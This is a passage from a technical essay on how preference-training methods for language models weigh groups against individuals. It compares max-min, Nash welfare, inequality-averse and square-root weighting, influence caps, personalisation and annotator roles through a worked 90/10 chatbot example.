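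With losses instead of utilities, the change is more gradual. If both groups pick their favoured answer 95 per cent of the time, the fitted preference for A falls steadily from 0.86 to 0.50 as $\chi$ rises from 0 to 4/9. A low $\beta$ restores much of the jump. At $\beta$ = 0.1, with a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives A 96 per cent of the time when $\chi$ is 0.35, 81 per cent when it is 0.40 and 50 per cent when it is 4/9.

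A developer who wants a middle outcome therefore has to choose a setting within a narrow range that shifts with the groups' stakes. In the utility version, halving the small group's stakes raises the threshold from 0.44 to 0.63. This is at least better than the pure max-min objective, which gives a group more when it has less at stake.

The result also depends on the fixed weights. Ramesh and colleagues mention equal weights for all groups as an option. In the example, these make the average over groups 0.5 whatever the policy, so any positive $\chi$ leads to $q$ = 0.5. The mixture is then a compromise between two ways of favouring groups, and group size has no effect.

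### Rules with adjustable aversion to inequality

A smoother approach is to let each person's claim weaken gradually as that person becomes better off. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, introduced a family of rules of this kind. With $N$ people, utilities $u_i$ and an inequality aversion $a$ above zero, the rule is

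$$W_a = -\frac{1}{a}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-a\,u_i}\right)$$

This approaches the average as $a$ approaches zero, and the minimum as $a$ grows without limit. In between, a small gain counts in proportion to $e^{-a u_i}$. A gain for somebody at 0.1 counts about twice as much as the same gain for somebody at 0.9 when $a$ is 1, and about 55 times as much when $a$ is 5.

Applied to what each person gets on average from the policy, the rule gives

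$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln 9}{2a} \qquad \text{for } a \ge \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

Below that threshold, the policy still always gives A. It gives A 72 per cent of the time at $a$ = 5 and 61 per cent at $a$ = 10. If the developer enters two equally weighted groups in the formula instead of 100 people, $q$ = 0.5 for every positive $a$. A developer who counts groups and cares only slightly about inequality therefore departs further from the majority's wishes than one who counts people and cares about inequality a great deal.

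Park and colleagues apply the formula differently, combining people's rewards for each answer before averaging over answers. In the example, neither answer is a compromise, because A gives 90 people a reward of 1 and 10 people 0, while B does the reverse. A has the higher combined reward at any finite $a$, so without a penalty for straying from the reference model, the policy always gives A. With the penalty, the policy sometimes gives B, and does so more often when $a$ is high, because a high $a$ shrinks the gap between the two combined rewards. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and $\beta$ = 0.1, an aversion of $a$ = 20 leads the policy to give A three times out of four. Which version is right depends on whether fairness should be judged for each answer or across many. For a chatbot that answers similar questions all day, judging across many answers seems better.

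High aversion also encourages labellers to misreport. Park and colleagues show that a single labeller can manipulate the minimum rule this way, because one very low reported reward can decide the outcome for everybody.

### Maximising the product of utilities

In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) brought a second family of functions from welfare economics into preference training. They cite a result that a welfare function meeting six conditions has only one adjustable number, here called $\rho$. One condition is that multiplying everybody's utility by the same factor does not change the ranking of outcomes. Another, the Pigou-Dalton principle, is that shifting utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one does no harm. Setting $\rho$ = 1 gives the average, $\rho$ = 0 gives Nash welfare (the product of all utilities),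 and letting $\rho$ go to minus infinity gives the max-min objective.

When the developer counts persons, the odds of A in the example are

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 9^{\,1/(1-\rho)} \qquad \text{for } \rho < 1$$

| Rule | $q$ when persons count equally | $q$ when groups count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average ($\rho$ = 1) | 1 | Any value |
| $\rho$ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Nash welfare ($\rho$ = 0) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
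| $\rho$ = −1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Max-min | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The six conditions do not help to choose between the columns. One of them, symmetry, requires the rule to treat all parties alike, but a party can be a person or a group, so symmetry can express equality between either persons or groups.

Nash welfare over persons gives the proportional outcome, the same $q$ = 0.9 that population-proportional alignment and the veto core give when there are two answers. Unlike the max-min objective, it does not favour a group for having less at stake. Halving the small group's utilities multiplies Nash welfare by the same constant under every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to one party's rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged, because Zhong and colleagues measure each party's utility from the worst outcome available to it. Like normalisation, this invariance solves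 the problem of incomparable reward scales but hides any real difference in stakes.

Maximising the product also produces compromises that a rule based on first choices misses. In the version of the chatbot example where the model can ask grieving users what would help, that question gives the majority 0.8 and the minority 0.5. Nash welfare over persons mixes 70 per cent of the question with 30 per cent of the secular reply. The majority then gets 0.83, the same as under random dictatorship, while the minority gets 0.38 instead of 0.15. Nash welfare over equally weighted groups always selects the question, which gives 0.80 and 0.50. The results for the two units of counting are much closer here than in the table, because a reply that both sides find acceptable reduces the conflict between them.

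The version that Zhong and colleagues analyse is limited to policies that always give the same response to the same prompt. If A and B are the only responses available, each gives somebody zero utility, so the product is zero either way and the developer cannot use it to choose between them. Reaching $q$ = 0.9 requires a policy that randomises and an objective that multiplies average utilities rather than averaging the products.

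They also suggest measuring utility relative to the reference model instead of the worst outcome, but with two opposed groups this baseline keeps the model where it started, as it did under max-min. Treating every person as a party requires estimating every person's reward. For a given amount of data per party, their bound on the resulting loss of welfare grows roughly in proportion to the number of parties.

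### Square-root weights

A developer can also choose fixed weights between the two extremes, for instance by weighting each group by the square root of its size. For groups with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Each member of the large group then has an influence of 0.83 and each member of the small group 2.5, a ratio of 3. The ratio would be 1 with equal standing for individuals and 9 with equal standing for groups.

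The best-known precedent is a voting rule that Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed in 1946 for assemblies in which each country's delegate casts all the country's votes as a bloc. If citizens vote independently and are equally likely to go either way, one person's chance of deciding the country's position falls with the square root of the population. Giving each delegate votes in proportion to the square root of its country's population offsets this, so citizens of large and small countries have roughly the same chance of deciding the final result.

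Penrose wanted people to have equal influence, and his reasoning depends on bloc votes, which preference training does not have. Each comparison shifts its group's average slightly, whatever the other members chose, so weighting groups by population already gives everyone the same influence. Without bloc votes, the square root is only a convenient midpoint, and the cube root would be about as justified.

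Its effect also depends on how the developer combines the weighted utilities. Under a weighted average, the large group still has more than half the weight, so the policy is still $q$ = 1. The only change is that members of the small group now need three times as much at stake as members of the large group to change the outcome, instead of nine times. Under a weighted product, in which the weights are exponents, the policy is $q$ = 0.75.

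Like equal group weights, square-root weights depend on where the developer draws the boundaries. If the developer splits the small group into two halves with identical preferences, their combined weight rises from 0.25 to 0.32, and the weighted product moves from $q$ = 0.75 to 0.68. Splitting the large group in half has the opposite effect.

### Caps on influence and floors under welfare

A developer can avoid group labels by limiting how much any one person counts. Suppose an adversary weights people to make the weighted average utility as low as possible, but can give no one more than $c$ times an equal share of the weight. The adversary will give the maximum weight to the worst-off people until no weight is left, so the developer ends up maximising the average utility of the worst-off $1/c$ of the population. In finance, this measure is called conditional value at risk and describes the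 average loss in the worst cases. A cap of 1 weights everyone equally, and removing the cap gives max-min over individuals.

With a cap of 2, the worst-off half of the population consists of the 10 people in the small group and 40 from the large one. Their average utility is $0.2(1-q) + 0.8q$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so the cap changes nothing. The same is true of any cap below 5. With a cap of 5, the worst-off fifth contains 10 people from each group, and every $q$ from 0.5 to 1 is equally good. Any cap above 5 gives $q = 0.5$, the same policy as max-min. The mixture of average and minimum had the same problem, and it switches at the same point, since each member of the small group has an influence of 5 when $\chi$ is 4/9.

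If the stakes are equal, a cap of $c$ lets a group force an even split only when its population share is above $1/(2c)$. A cap of 5 protects groups larger than 10 per cent, and a cap of 2 protects groups larger than 25 per cent. A cap suits people who think that a tenth of the population has a claim to equal outcomes and a single dissenter does not, although few of them would want that claim to begin abruptly at a threshold.

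Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues took a related approach in 2018. They worried that minority users of a system such as a speech recogniser would leave because it served them badly, which would reduce their share of the data and make the service even worse. They trained for the worst case over all reweightings of the data within a certain distance of the original, which limits the loss of any sufficiently large group without identifying its members. If applied to preference training, this approach would share a weakness of group robust preference optimization, because it would give extra weight to inconsistent raters as well as neglected ones.

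Setting a floor avoids the jump. The developer maximises average utility, but only among policies that give everybody at least a utility of $b$. In the example, the policy is $q = 1-b$, so a floor of 0.2 gives A 80 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several ways of choosing the level:

- Nobody does worse than under a model that picks answers at random. In the example, this already requires $q$ = 0.5.
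- Nobody does worse than under random dictatorship, which gives $q$ = 0.9.
- Nobody loses more than a chosen fraction of the most they could have gained over random answers. A fraction of 0.5 gives $q$ = 0.75.

In practice, the floors apply to a person's average over all queries, so somebody who loses on one question can make up for it on another. But the number of people below the floor makes no difference, as in max-min. A floor of 0.2 leads to $q$ = 0.8 whether ten people in a hundred want B or one in a million, so one person with unusual preferences can leave everyone else much worse off. Floors can also apply to group averages, in which case groups of very different sizes can have the same floor.

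### Weights that adapt during training

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a method that adjusts group weights as training proceeds. They designed it for federated training, in which groups keep their preference data to themselves and send only scores to a central server. Each round works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of questions. Every group scores each answer between 0 and 1, using its own fixed model of what its members prefer.
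2. The server calculates a weight for each group from its running average score $h_g$: $\;\alpha_g = e^{(1-h_g)/T} \big/ \sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/T}$, with $T$ = 0.1.
3. The server combines the groups' scores $r_g$ for each answer into one reward, $\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, where $N$ is now the number of groups. If the groups' scores are already almost equal, it uses the plain average instead.
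4. The model takes a reinforcement learning step towards higher rewards, and the server updates each running average to 80 per cent of its old value plus 20 per cent of the group's latest mean score.

For example, if two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The better-served group keeps some weight, whereas MaxMin-RLHF would give it none in that round. Averaging over past rounds prevents one unusual batch from reversing the weights.

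The third step uses Park and colleagues' formula, but with positive exponents, which on their own slightly favour unequal scores. The protection comes entirely from the second step, whose weights have the same form as those in Park and colleagues' rule with an aversion of $1/T = 10$, applied to what each group has received on average.

In the 90/10 example, the weights keep moving towards whichever group has done worse, so the policy settles around $q$ = 0.5. If the small group has half as much at stake, the policy settles at $q$ = 0.38, a little above the 0.33 that max-min gives. The method therefore compromises between the average group and the worst-served group. It does not compromise between groups and persons, because every group takes part as one client whatever its size.

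A developer could account for the number of persons in each group by multiplying each weight by the group's population share before rescaling. The policy would then settle at $q$ = 0.61, by the formula for Park and colleagues' family. Srewa and colleagues do not make this adjustment. Their baseline, average aggregation, also counts groups equally, so an improvement over it is not evidence about weighting persons equally.

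### More data without more weight

A small group can do badly because others outvote it, which extra weight can address, or because the developer has too little data to know what it wants, which calls for more data from the group. Survey researchers routinely collect extra data without giving extra weight, by interviewing more members of a small group than its size warrants and then weighting the answers back to population shares.

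Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 comparisons. Proportional sampling takes 900 from the large group and 100 from the small one. If the developer instead takes 500 from each, each comparison gets a weight of 0.0002 if it comes from the small group and 0.0018 if it comes from the large one. Everybody's influence is still 1. If 80 per cent of each group prefers some response, the standard error of the small group's estimate falls from 4.0 to 1.8 percentage points. The estimate becomes less precise for the large group, where the error rises from 1.3 to 1.8 points, and for the population as a whole, where it rises from about 1.3 to 1.6.

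Better data does not change the best policy in the example, which is still $q$ = 1, because the developer already knows that the small group wants B. It helps where groups do not conflict, for instance when the majority has no strong view or when a question mainly concerns members of the small group.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply a welfare function to data collection. In their setting, a language model predicts most people's choices from short profiles, and the developer can afford human labels for only some of the comparisons. The predictions are worse for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues define a person's supervision utility $U_i$ as one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person, with an error of zero wherever the developer has bought the true label. They aim to spend the budget in the way that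 maximises a weighted sum over people, using the same parameter $\rho$ as in the table above.

The method buys one label at a time, always choosing the comparison with the largest estimated gain, which is approximately proportional to

$$s_{ij} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

The first factor is the expected error in the predicted label for person $i$ on question $j$, which the method estimates using other language models. The second is a fixed priority for the person. The third is larger for people whose labels are currently poor, and a small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps it from growing too large. In the main experiments ($\rho$ = −5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.5), the same reduction in error counts about 2.5 times as much for a person whose labels are at 0.7 as for one whose labels are at 0.9. Ding and colleagues prove that buying labels in this order is optimal for the estimated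 welfare, so the developer doesn't have to search over combinations.

The final training loss still gives every comparison the same weight, whether a person or a model supplied the label. People on whom the developer spends more are therefore represented more accurately but get no additional votes. When 20 per cent of the comparisons had true labels, the trained models closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average predictive quality between using only predicted labels and using only true ones. The "human" labels in these tests came from artificial personas with synthetic preferences, and real raters would probably be less consistent.

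### What reweighting can reach

Most of these compromises require the developer to weight people or groups differently, which is possible only if the data records who made each choice. In a linear setting, Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary preference training can reach any weighted average of people's utility functions, including the one that weights everyone equally, if the developer can vary the weights by person and by question. If the labels are anonymous and all count equally, training can reach at most one target, however the developer changes the mix of questions.

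Giving people's welfare equal weight can require giving their labels unequal weight, because choice probability is a nonlinear function of utility. Suppose one person prefers the first of two responses by 4 units and another prefers the second by 1. Their average utility gap is 1.5 in favour of the first response, which corresponds to a choice probability of 82 per cent. But the two people choose the first response 98 and 27 per cent of the time, an average of only 63 per cent. To reach 82 per cent, the developer has to give the first person's label 77 per cent of the weight on this question. On another question, where the second person cares more, the second person's label would need more weight.

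This is possible in principle, but to calculate the right weights, the developer must already know everyone's utility function well, including its scale. The reachable targets are also limited, because on every question the strength of the trained model's preference must lie between those of the two people who differ most.

Reweighting can help majorities as easily as minorities. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed in the same year that suitable weights in the Bradley-Terry loss can make the learned rewards respect unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities. In the 90/10 example, a reward model trained with these weights would rank A first.

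### Giving people different answers

Everybody in the example can get a utility of 1 if the model knows each user's group, as it does when Ramesh and colleagues add the group to the prompt. *Position*, a 2026 paper in favour of personalised training, argues that aggregation optimises for an average user who may not exist.

A model can serve both groups well even if it sometimes guesses the user's group wrongly. Suppose it infers the group from the conversation, is right 90 per cent of the time for members of both groups, and answers according to its guess. Everybody then gets 0.9 on average. The population average is also 0.9 when the model always gives A, but the small group does not benefit. If the guess is right 80 per cent of the time, everybody gets 0.8 on average, still far better than the 0.5 from the max-min policy without any information about the user.

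A developer who maximises the average across persons would still ignore the less accurate guess, because 69 per cent of the users it assigns to the small group would belong to the large one. Personalisation thus reduces the disagreement between the two kinds of equality but does not entirely remove it. It also requires people to reveal things such as their religion, or the model to infer them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates personalised methods for fairness and unintended effects as well as performance.

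A model can also show several answers and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, compare a model that offers $k$ responses with any rival that offers one. They measure success by the chance that a random user likes at least one of the $k$ responses as much as the rival's. The best success rate that any method can guarantee is $k/(k+1)$, which is a half for one response, two thirds for two and 90 per cent for nine. To meet this guarantee, the model must include any response that is the favourite of more than $1/(k+1)$ of the population, so a 10 per cent group is sure to see its favourite only if the model offers at least ten. When only two answers are possible, showing both includes everyone's favourite.

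To achieve the guarantee, Cai and Zheng propose training the model for the number of responses it will offer, in a game among $k+1$ copies of the model. Sampling an ordinary model repeatedly is not enough, because models trained to find the majority's favourite tend to give it almost every time, so the extra samples repeat the first. Cai and Zheng prove that sampling from a model trained with Nash learning cannot guarantee appreciably more than a half, however many responses the user sees.

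The 90/10 example shows why this changes the best policy even when persons count equally. Suppose the model draws $k$ answers independently, and a user gets a utility of 1 if at least one answer is the one they prefer. The policy with the highest average utility across persons is then as follows.

| Answers shown | Best $q$ | Large group's utility | Small group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
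| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A first copy of B helps somebody who wants B far more than a second copy of A helps somebody who already has one. With five answers, the model serves the small group nearly as well as the large one without giving anybody extra influence, but users have to read more. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small additional model could select the answer for the user, but that brings back the need to guess what the user wants.

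None of this helps when people have to share the output. Wojtowicz and colleagues start with decisions that affect more than one person, such as allocating kidneys and distributing donated food. Two patients cannot both receive the same kidney, however accurately the model predicts their preferences. Language models produce shared outputs too, such as a summary for a divided committee or a decision to remove a post from a forum. If similar decisions recur, a developer can divide them between the groups over time. For a single decision, even a proportional lottery gives the small group only one chance in ten.

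## What the feedback is for and which groups should count

Developers may ask people to compare responses because they need help applying their own standards, want to learn something, or think the public should have a say. Each purpose calls for different raters and sometimes different weights, so the dispute over whether to treat groups or individuals equally may partly come from disagreement about what the feedback is for. The dispute also depends on whether a group can represent its members, since protecting a group does little for a member who does not want what most of the group wants.

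### Three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who supply the comparisons. In the extension model, they apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Designers should choose annotators who judge as they would, and can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened out annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Neither equality between groups nor equality between individuals matters in this model, because the annotators have no independent claim to influence.

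In the evidence model, annotators tell designers facts the designers don't already know. Some of these facts are about a community's views, such as what it considers offensive, and the natural source for them is a sample that mirrors the community. Others don't depend on anybody's views, such as whether a medical dose is correct. For these, Coyne argues that diversity matters more than proportion, because the people a response could harm are often best placed to foresee the harm. A developer can therefore justify recruiting more of them than their share of the population would require.

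In the authority model, annotators' judgments bind the designers because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature whose authority rests on being a random or representative selection of the public. This favours proportional representation, except perhaps for minorities too small to qualify for a representative, which some people think should still have some influence.

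The exception supports much less than equality between groups. A group that makes up one person in 500 would get an average of 0.29 seats on a panel of 145, the size that Sana and colleagues used. Guaranteeing it one seat would give the group a weight of 0.7 per cent and each member an influence of about 3.4. If it were one of two groups with equal weights, each member's influence would be 250.

### How far the roles settle the dispute

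Coyne places group robust preference optimization under the authority model, because Ramesh and colleagues defend it as a way of serving all groups equitably. But if annotators have authority because they represent the population, that does not explain why some should count nine times as much as others. Supporters of the method need a further argument, such as the one about persistent minorities. Coyne accepts that choosing how to combine the judgments takes moral argument beyond the authority model, and that the answer may include weighting by group.

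In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge draws a related distinction between deliberation, in which representatives try to understand an issue, and aggregation, in which they combine their votes. She argues that a deliberating body should ideally include at least one person who can speak for each group that might add relevant information. This argument is hard to apply to the weights given to raters in preference training, since raters do not deliberate. It applies better to earlier stages, when people write the prompts, the candidate responses and the principles a model should follow, because reweighting raters cannot add a response that nobody wrote.

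Evidence about facts can justify unequal weights more directly. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* describes earlier research on offensive statements, according to which a majority vote may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators. Suppose that targeted people judge such statements correctly 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 60 per cent, and that errors are independent. The most accurate weighted vote gives each person a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is that person's chance of being right. A targeted person then counts 5.4 times as much as someone who isn't targeted, but only on questions where targeted people know more.

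Members of a small group can deserve extra weight even if they know no more than others. People with similar backgrounds may make similar mistakes, in which case the ninetieth member of a group adds less information than the first. Suppose that everyone estimates the same fact, and that a fraction $\rho$ of the variance in people's errors is common to their group. To minimise the error of the combined estimate, a group of $n$ annotators should have a weight proportional to

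$$\frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

If $\rho$ is zero, each person counts equally. If $\rho$ is 0.06 and there are 90 annotators from one group and 10 from another, the best weights for the groups are 0.69 and 0.31, which give each member of the small group about four times as much influence as each member of the large one. With 900 and 100 annotators, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47 and the ratio is nearly 8. Individual errors average out in a large sample but shared errors remain, so as the groups grow, each counts more like a single source of evidence.

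This is probably the best argument for near-equal group weights that does not rely on fairness. But it works only if one answer is right for everybody. When grieving users want different replies, a group's shared leaning is a preference rather than a mistake, and averaging it out would remove the information the feedback was meant to collect. Evidence can show that 10 per cent of people want the religious reply, but it cannot settle how often the model should give it.

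Proportional representation also requires deciding which population to represent. Zheng and colleagues note that women make up 33.0 per cent of current chief executives in the United States but 49.8 per cent of residents, so the choice can change a group's share substantially. They argue that whoever sets a target must defend the relationship that makes a population relevant before dividing the weight among its members. For a chatbot, the relevant population could be its current users or everyone its answers affect. The two will differ if badly served groups stop using the model, as Hashimoto and colleagues feared.

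### How well a label predicts a person's views

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial language models' answers to survey questions about values and opinions with those of 50,116 people from 29 European countries and Israel. Each person received a score between 0 and 1 for how closely their answers matched each model's. Country of residence alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 per cent of the variance in these scores, depending on the model. Country together with 15 other traits, including education, income and religion, explained between 27.8 and 42.8 per cent. More than half of the variance was therefore between people who shared all 16 traits.

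The percentages describe agreement with a model, not the values themselves. If a model answers 5 on a ten-point scale, a person who answers 3 and a person who answers 7 agree with it equally, although they disagree with each other. The percentages also depend on the questions asked. On 21 questions about basic personal values, country alone explained much less of the variance for six of the ten models. Wightman and colleagues also describe an unresolved debate among survey researchers. Some argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others defend nations as powerful cultural units.

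A study of people's choices between chatbot responses also found wide variation within countries. Zhang and colleagues showed responses that leaned towards different values to nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The values varied along two dimensions, one from traditional to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations.

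Demographic traits explained even less of people's judgments of offensive language. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which several people had labelled each text. No single trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in labels for the same text. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71 per cent, and two annotators from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

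Group averages can differ widely even when figures like these are low. If 62.5 per cent of one group and 37.5 per cent of an equally large group call a text offensive, the gap is 25 points, yet group membership explains only about 6 per cent of the variation. Wang and colleagues similarly found that giving a language model annotators' demographics hardly helped it predict individual labels but improved estimates of group and population averages, because individual differences cancel out in an average. A developer can therefore learn something about a group without learning much about any particular member.

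The chatbot example assumes far more uniform groups. When 95 per cent of the majority and 5 per cent of the minority choose the secular reply, membership explains about 61 per cent of the variation, roughly ten times the highest figure Wang and colleagues report. Religion may predict a preference for religious replies much better than it predicts judgments of offensiveness.

Some of the unexplained variation is not stable preference. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25 per cent of the time. But individual tastes also seem to matter. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated users' tastes from about 115,000 comparisons on Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous responses from two models. They then simulated a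 system that picks the best of ten models' responses. The estimates imply that users would prefer its choice to the best single model's response 54 per cent of the time if the system uses only the prompt, and 65 per cent if it also uses information about the user's tastes.

A test with real users found less benefit from adapting a model to the individual. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants in the PRISM study back two years later to talk to several models without knowing which was which. A model adapted to each person's earlier ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. The difference may have been small because the earlier ratings were out of date or because the training method was imperfect.

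### Dissenters inside a group

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, show that a model trained for a single group can drift towards that group's majority. They had GPT-3.5 write dialogues based on survey answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and trained separate models for each country. Each model stated an opinion, then gave a reply that expressed it. The table shows the distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the country's, from 0 (identical) to 1, for the larger of the two model sizes tested.

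| Country | After initial fine-tuning | After direct preference optimization | After Group Distributional Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Pakistan | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| South Africa | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

Group Distributional Preference Optimization adds two terms to the training loss. One penalises any gap between the model's distribution of opinions and the group's. The other applies direct preference optimization to replies conditioned on a stated opinion, so that comparisons from people with opposing opinions no longer cancel out. In effect, the method makes outcomes proportional within the group. But it handles only one group at a time, so it doesn't provide a way to weigh several groups against one another. The experiments also used small models and synthetic dialogues.

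Max-min training over groups does not protect dissenters in this way, because it uses each group's average. Suppose that 90 of 100 people want answer A, seven want B and three want C, and the developer treats the ten who want B or C as one group. That group's average utility is 0.7 times the probability of B plus 0.3 times the probability of C, so B raises it more than C does. The max-min policy therefore gives A 41 per cent of the time, B 59 per cent and C never.

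The seven get their answer more often than they would in a united group, where they would get it half the time. The three dissenters never get theirs, which pulls down the group's average. The developer has to give B more often to make up for this, but that doesn't benefit the dissenters.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities view reclaimed slurs, warns against assuming that all members of a targeted group experience hateful language alike. Choosing raters by group therefore leaves open which members to ask. Political theorists face the same problem with legislatures. *Preferable descriptive representatives* points out that the literature supporting representation of disadvantaged groups by their own members had not set out criteria for choosing among those members. In preference training, the mix of raters within a group can also differ from the mix of users in that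 group. *TPO* (2026) notes that standard group-robust training treats the distribution inside each group as fixed, so it does not guard against this mismatch.

### Labels, self-chosen membership and learned clusters

Demographic labels are useful because outsiders can often check them and some correspond to known disadvantages. But the most informative label depends on the question. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models reflect communities' views, found that religion mattered most for opinions about citizenship, while social status affected opinions about the role of government. In *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender improved predictions of opinion distributions by 0.199 on one benchmark and only 0.023 on another. A fixed list of groups will therefore fit some prompts much better than others. A model that relies on labels may also exaggerate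 the differences between groups, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking for stereotypes and testing accuracy within each group.

Raters could instead choose their own groups. This respects their views of which identities matter to them, and it has a precedent in debates about power-sharing between ethnic groups. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* looks for electoral rules that give minorities more than a proportional share of seats without fixing the list of groups in advance. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues also preferred being asked for their preferences to having them inferred from demographics, although the question was about personalisation rather than weights.

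Self-chosen membership is easy to abuse when groups have equal standing. In the 90/10 example, suppose that 11 of the 90 people who want A register as members of the small group. That group then has 21 members, most of whom want A, so both groups' averages rise as the model gives A more often. The max-min policy goes from giving A half the time to always giving it. Under a rule that counts only persons, changing one's label has no effect.

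A third possibility is to group people by their choices, as the clustering step of MaxMin-RLHF does. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree, so it needs no demographic data. Dryzek and Niemeyer's *Discursive Representation* (2008) defends a similar idea in political theory. It argues that democracies can represent discourses, or shared ways of understanding an issue, as well as persons and groups, and it proposes a formal Chamber of Discourses. Clusters of like-minded people should contain fewer dissenters than demographic groups, so a cluster's average is a better guide to what its members want.

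But the clusters may not correspond to any real division. In the simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues, the clusters matched the three true groups with a score of 0.44, where 0 is the score expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore calls for evidence that hidden groups are stable as well as useful for prediction. Even an accurate cluster, such as people who like short answers, may have no special moral claim. Its members may not know they belong to it, which makes it hard for them to object to how the developer grouped them. The number of clusters the developer chooses to look for can also change the policy.

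### People with several identities

A model can treat every demographic group equally on average and still neglect people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose there are equal numbers of young women, young men, older women and older men. Young women and older men want A, while young men and older women want B. A model that always gives A provides an average utility of 0.5 to women, men, young people and older people, but young men and older women never get the answer they want. Max-min over the four single-trait groups would not detect a problem, because their averages are 0.5 under every policy.

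The developer could treat each combination of traits as a group, but the combinations soon outnumber the raters. Sana and colleagues set quotas for seven attributes. If each had only three categories, there would be 2,187 combinations, more than the 1,394 raters in their data. Wightman and colleagues give some reason to think extreme cases are uncommon. Allowing traits to interact hardly improved their predictions for most models, which suggests that the effects of different traits mostly add up. Single traits are still not sufficient, since in *CommunityBench*, predictions of individuals' views were most accurate when they combined several identities.

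Equal group weights also become harder to interpret when people belong to several groups. Suppose 10 per cent of people are religious, 10 per cent speak a minority language, and the two traits are independent. If religious people, secular people, minority-language speakers and majority-language speakers each get a quarter of the weight, a person in both minorities has 5 times the average influence, a person in one has 2.8 times, and a person in neither has 0.56 times. These weights reflect only how rare each trait is. Some people will welcome the result because disadvantages can compound, but adding a third trait that has nothing to do with disadvantage, such as left-handedness, would raise left-handers' influence in the same way.

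### How boundaries change the result

Redrawing the groups can change the policy even if nobody's preferences change. The table shows how often the model gives A in the 90/10 example under the max-min rule and under the Nash rule (the product of utilities), applied first to groups and then to individuals.

| Groups the developer recognises | Max-min over groups | Product over groups | Product over persons |
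|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 45, 45 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Ten groups of 10, one of which wants B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Recognising the 10 per cent as a group moves the max-min policy from 1 to 0.5. Splitting the majority into two identical groups then does not change the max-min policy, because a duplicate does not affect the minimum. The split does change the product over groups, because the majority's utility now enters twice. If all groups are the same size, the product over groups gives the same result as the product over persons, which never depends on the group boundaries.

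Research on bargaining shows why population weights are special in this respect. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions in which a group of $c$ people has bargaining power proportional to $c^{\alpha}$. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives every group the same power, and an $\alpha$ of 1 makes power proportional to size. Splitting a group into two equal halves multiplies its combined power by

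$$2^{\,1-\alpha}$$

The split doubles the group's power when $\alpha$ is 0 and raises it by 41 per cent under the square-root rule. The group's power stays the same only when $\alpha$ is 1. Chae and Heidhues (2004) use a related model in *A group bargaining solution* and find that a person may do worse bargaining as a member of a group than alone.

Splitting a group of people who want the same thing doesn't affect the max-min result, but recognising groups that want different things can change it. Suppose 91 per cent of people want A, and nine groups of 1 per cent each want a different answer. If the developer recognises all ten groups, max-min gives each answer 10 per cent of the time. Every group has a weight of 0.1, so a member of a small group has 91 times the influence of a member of the large one. Average utility across persons is 0.10, compared with 0.91 if the model always gives A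 and 0.83 under the product over persons.

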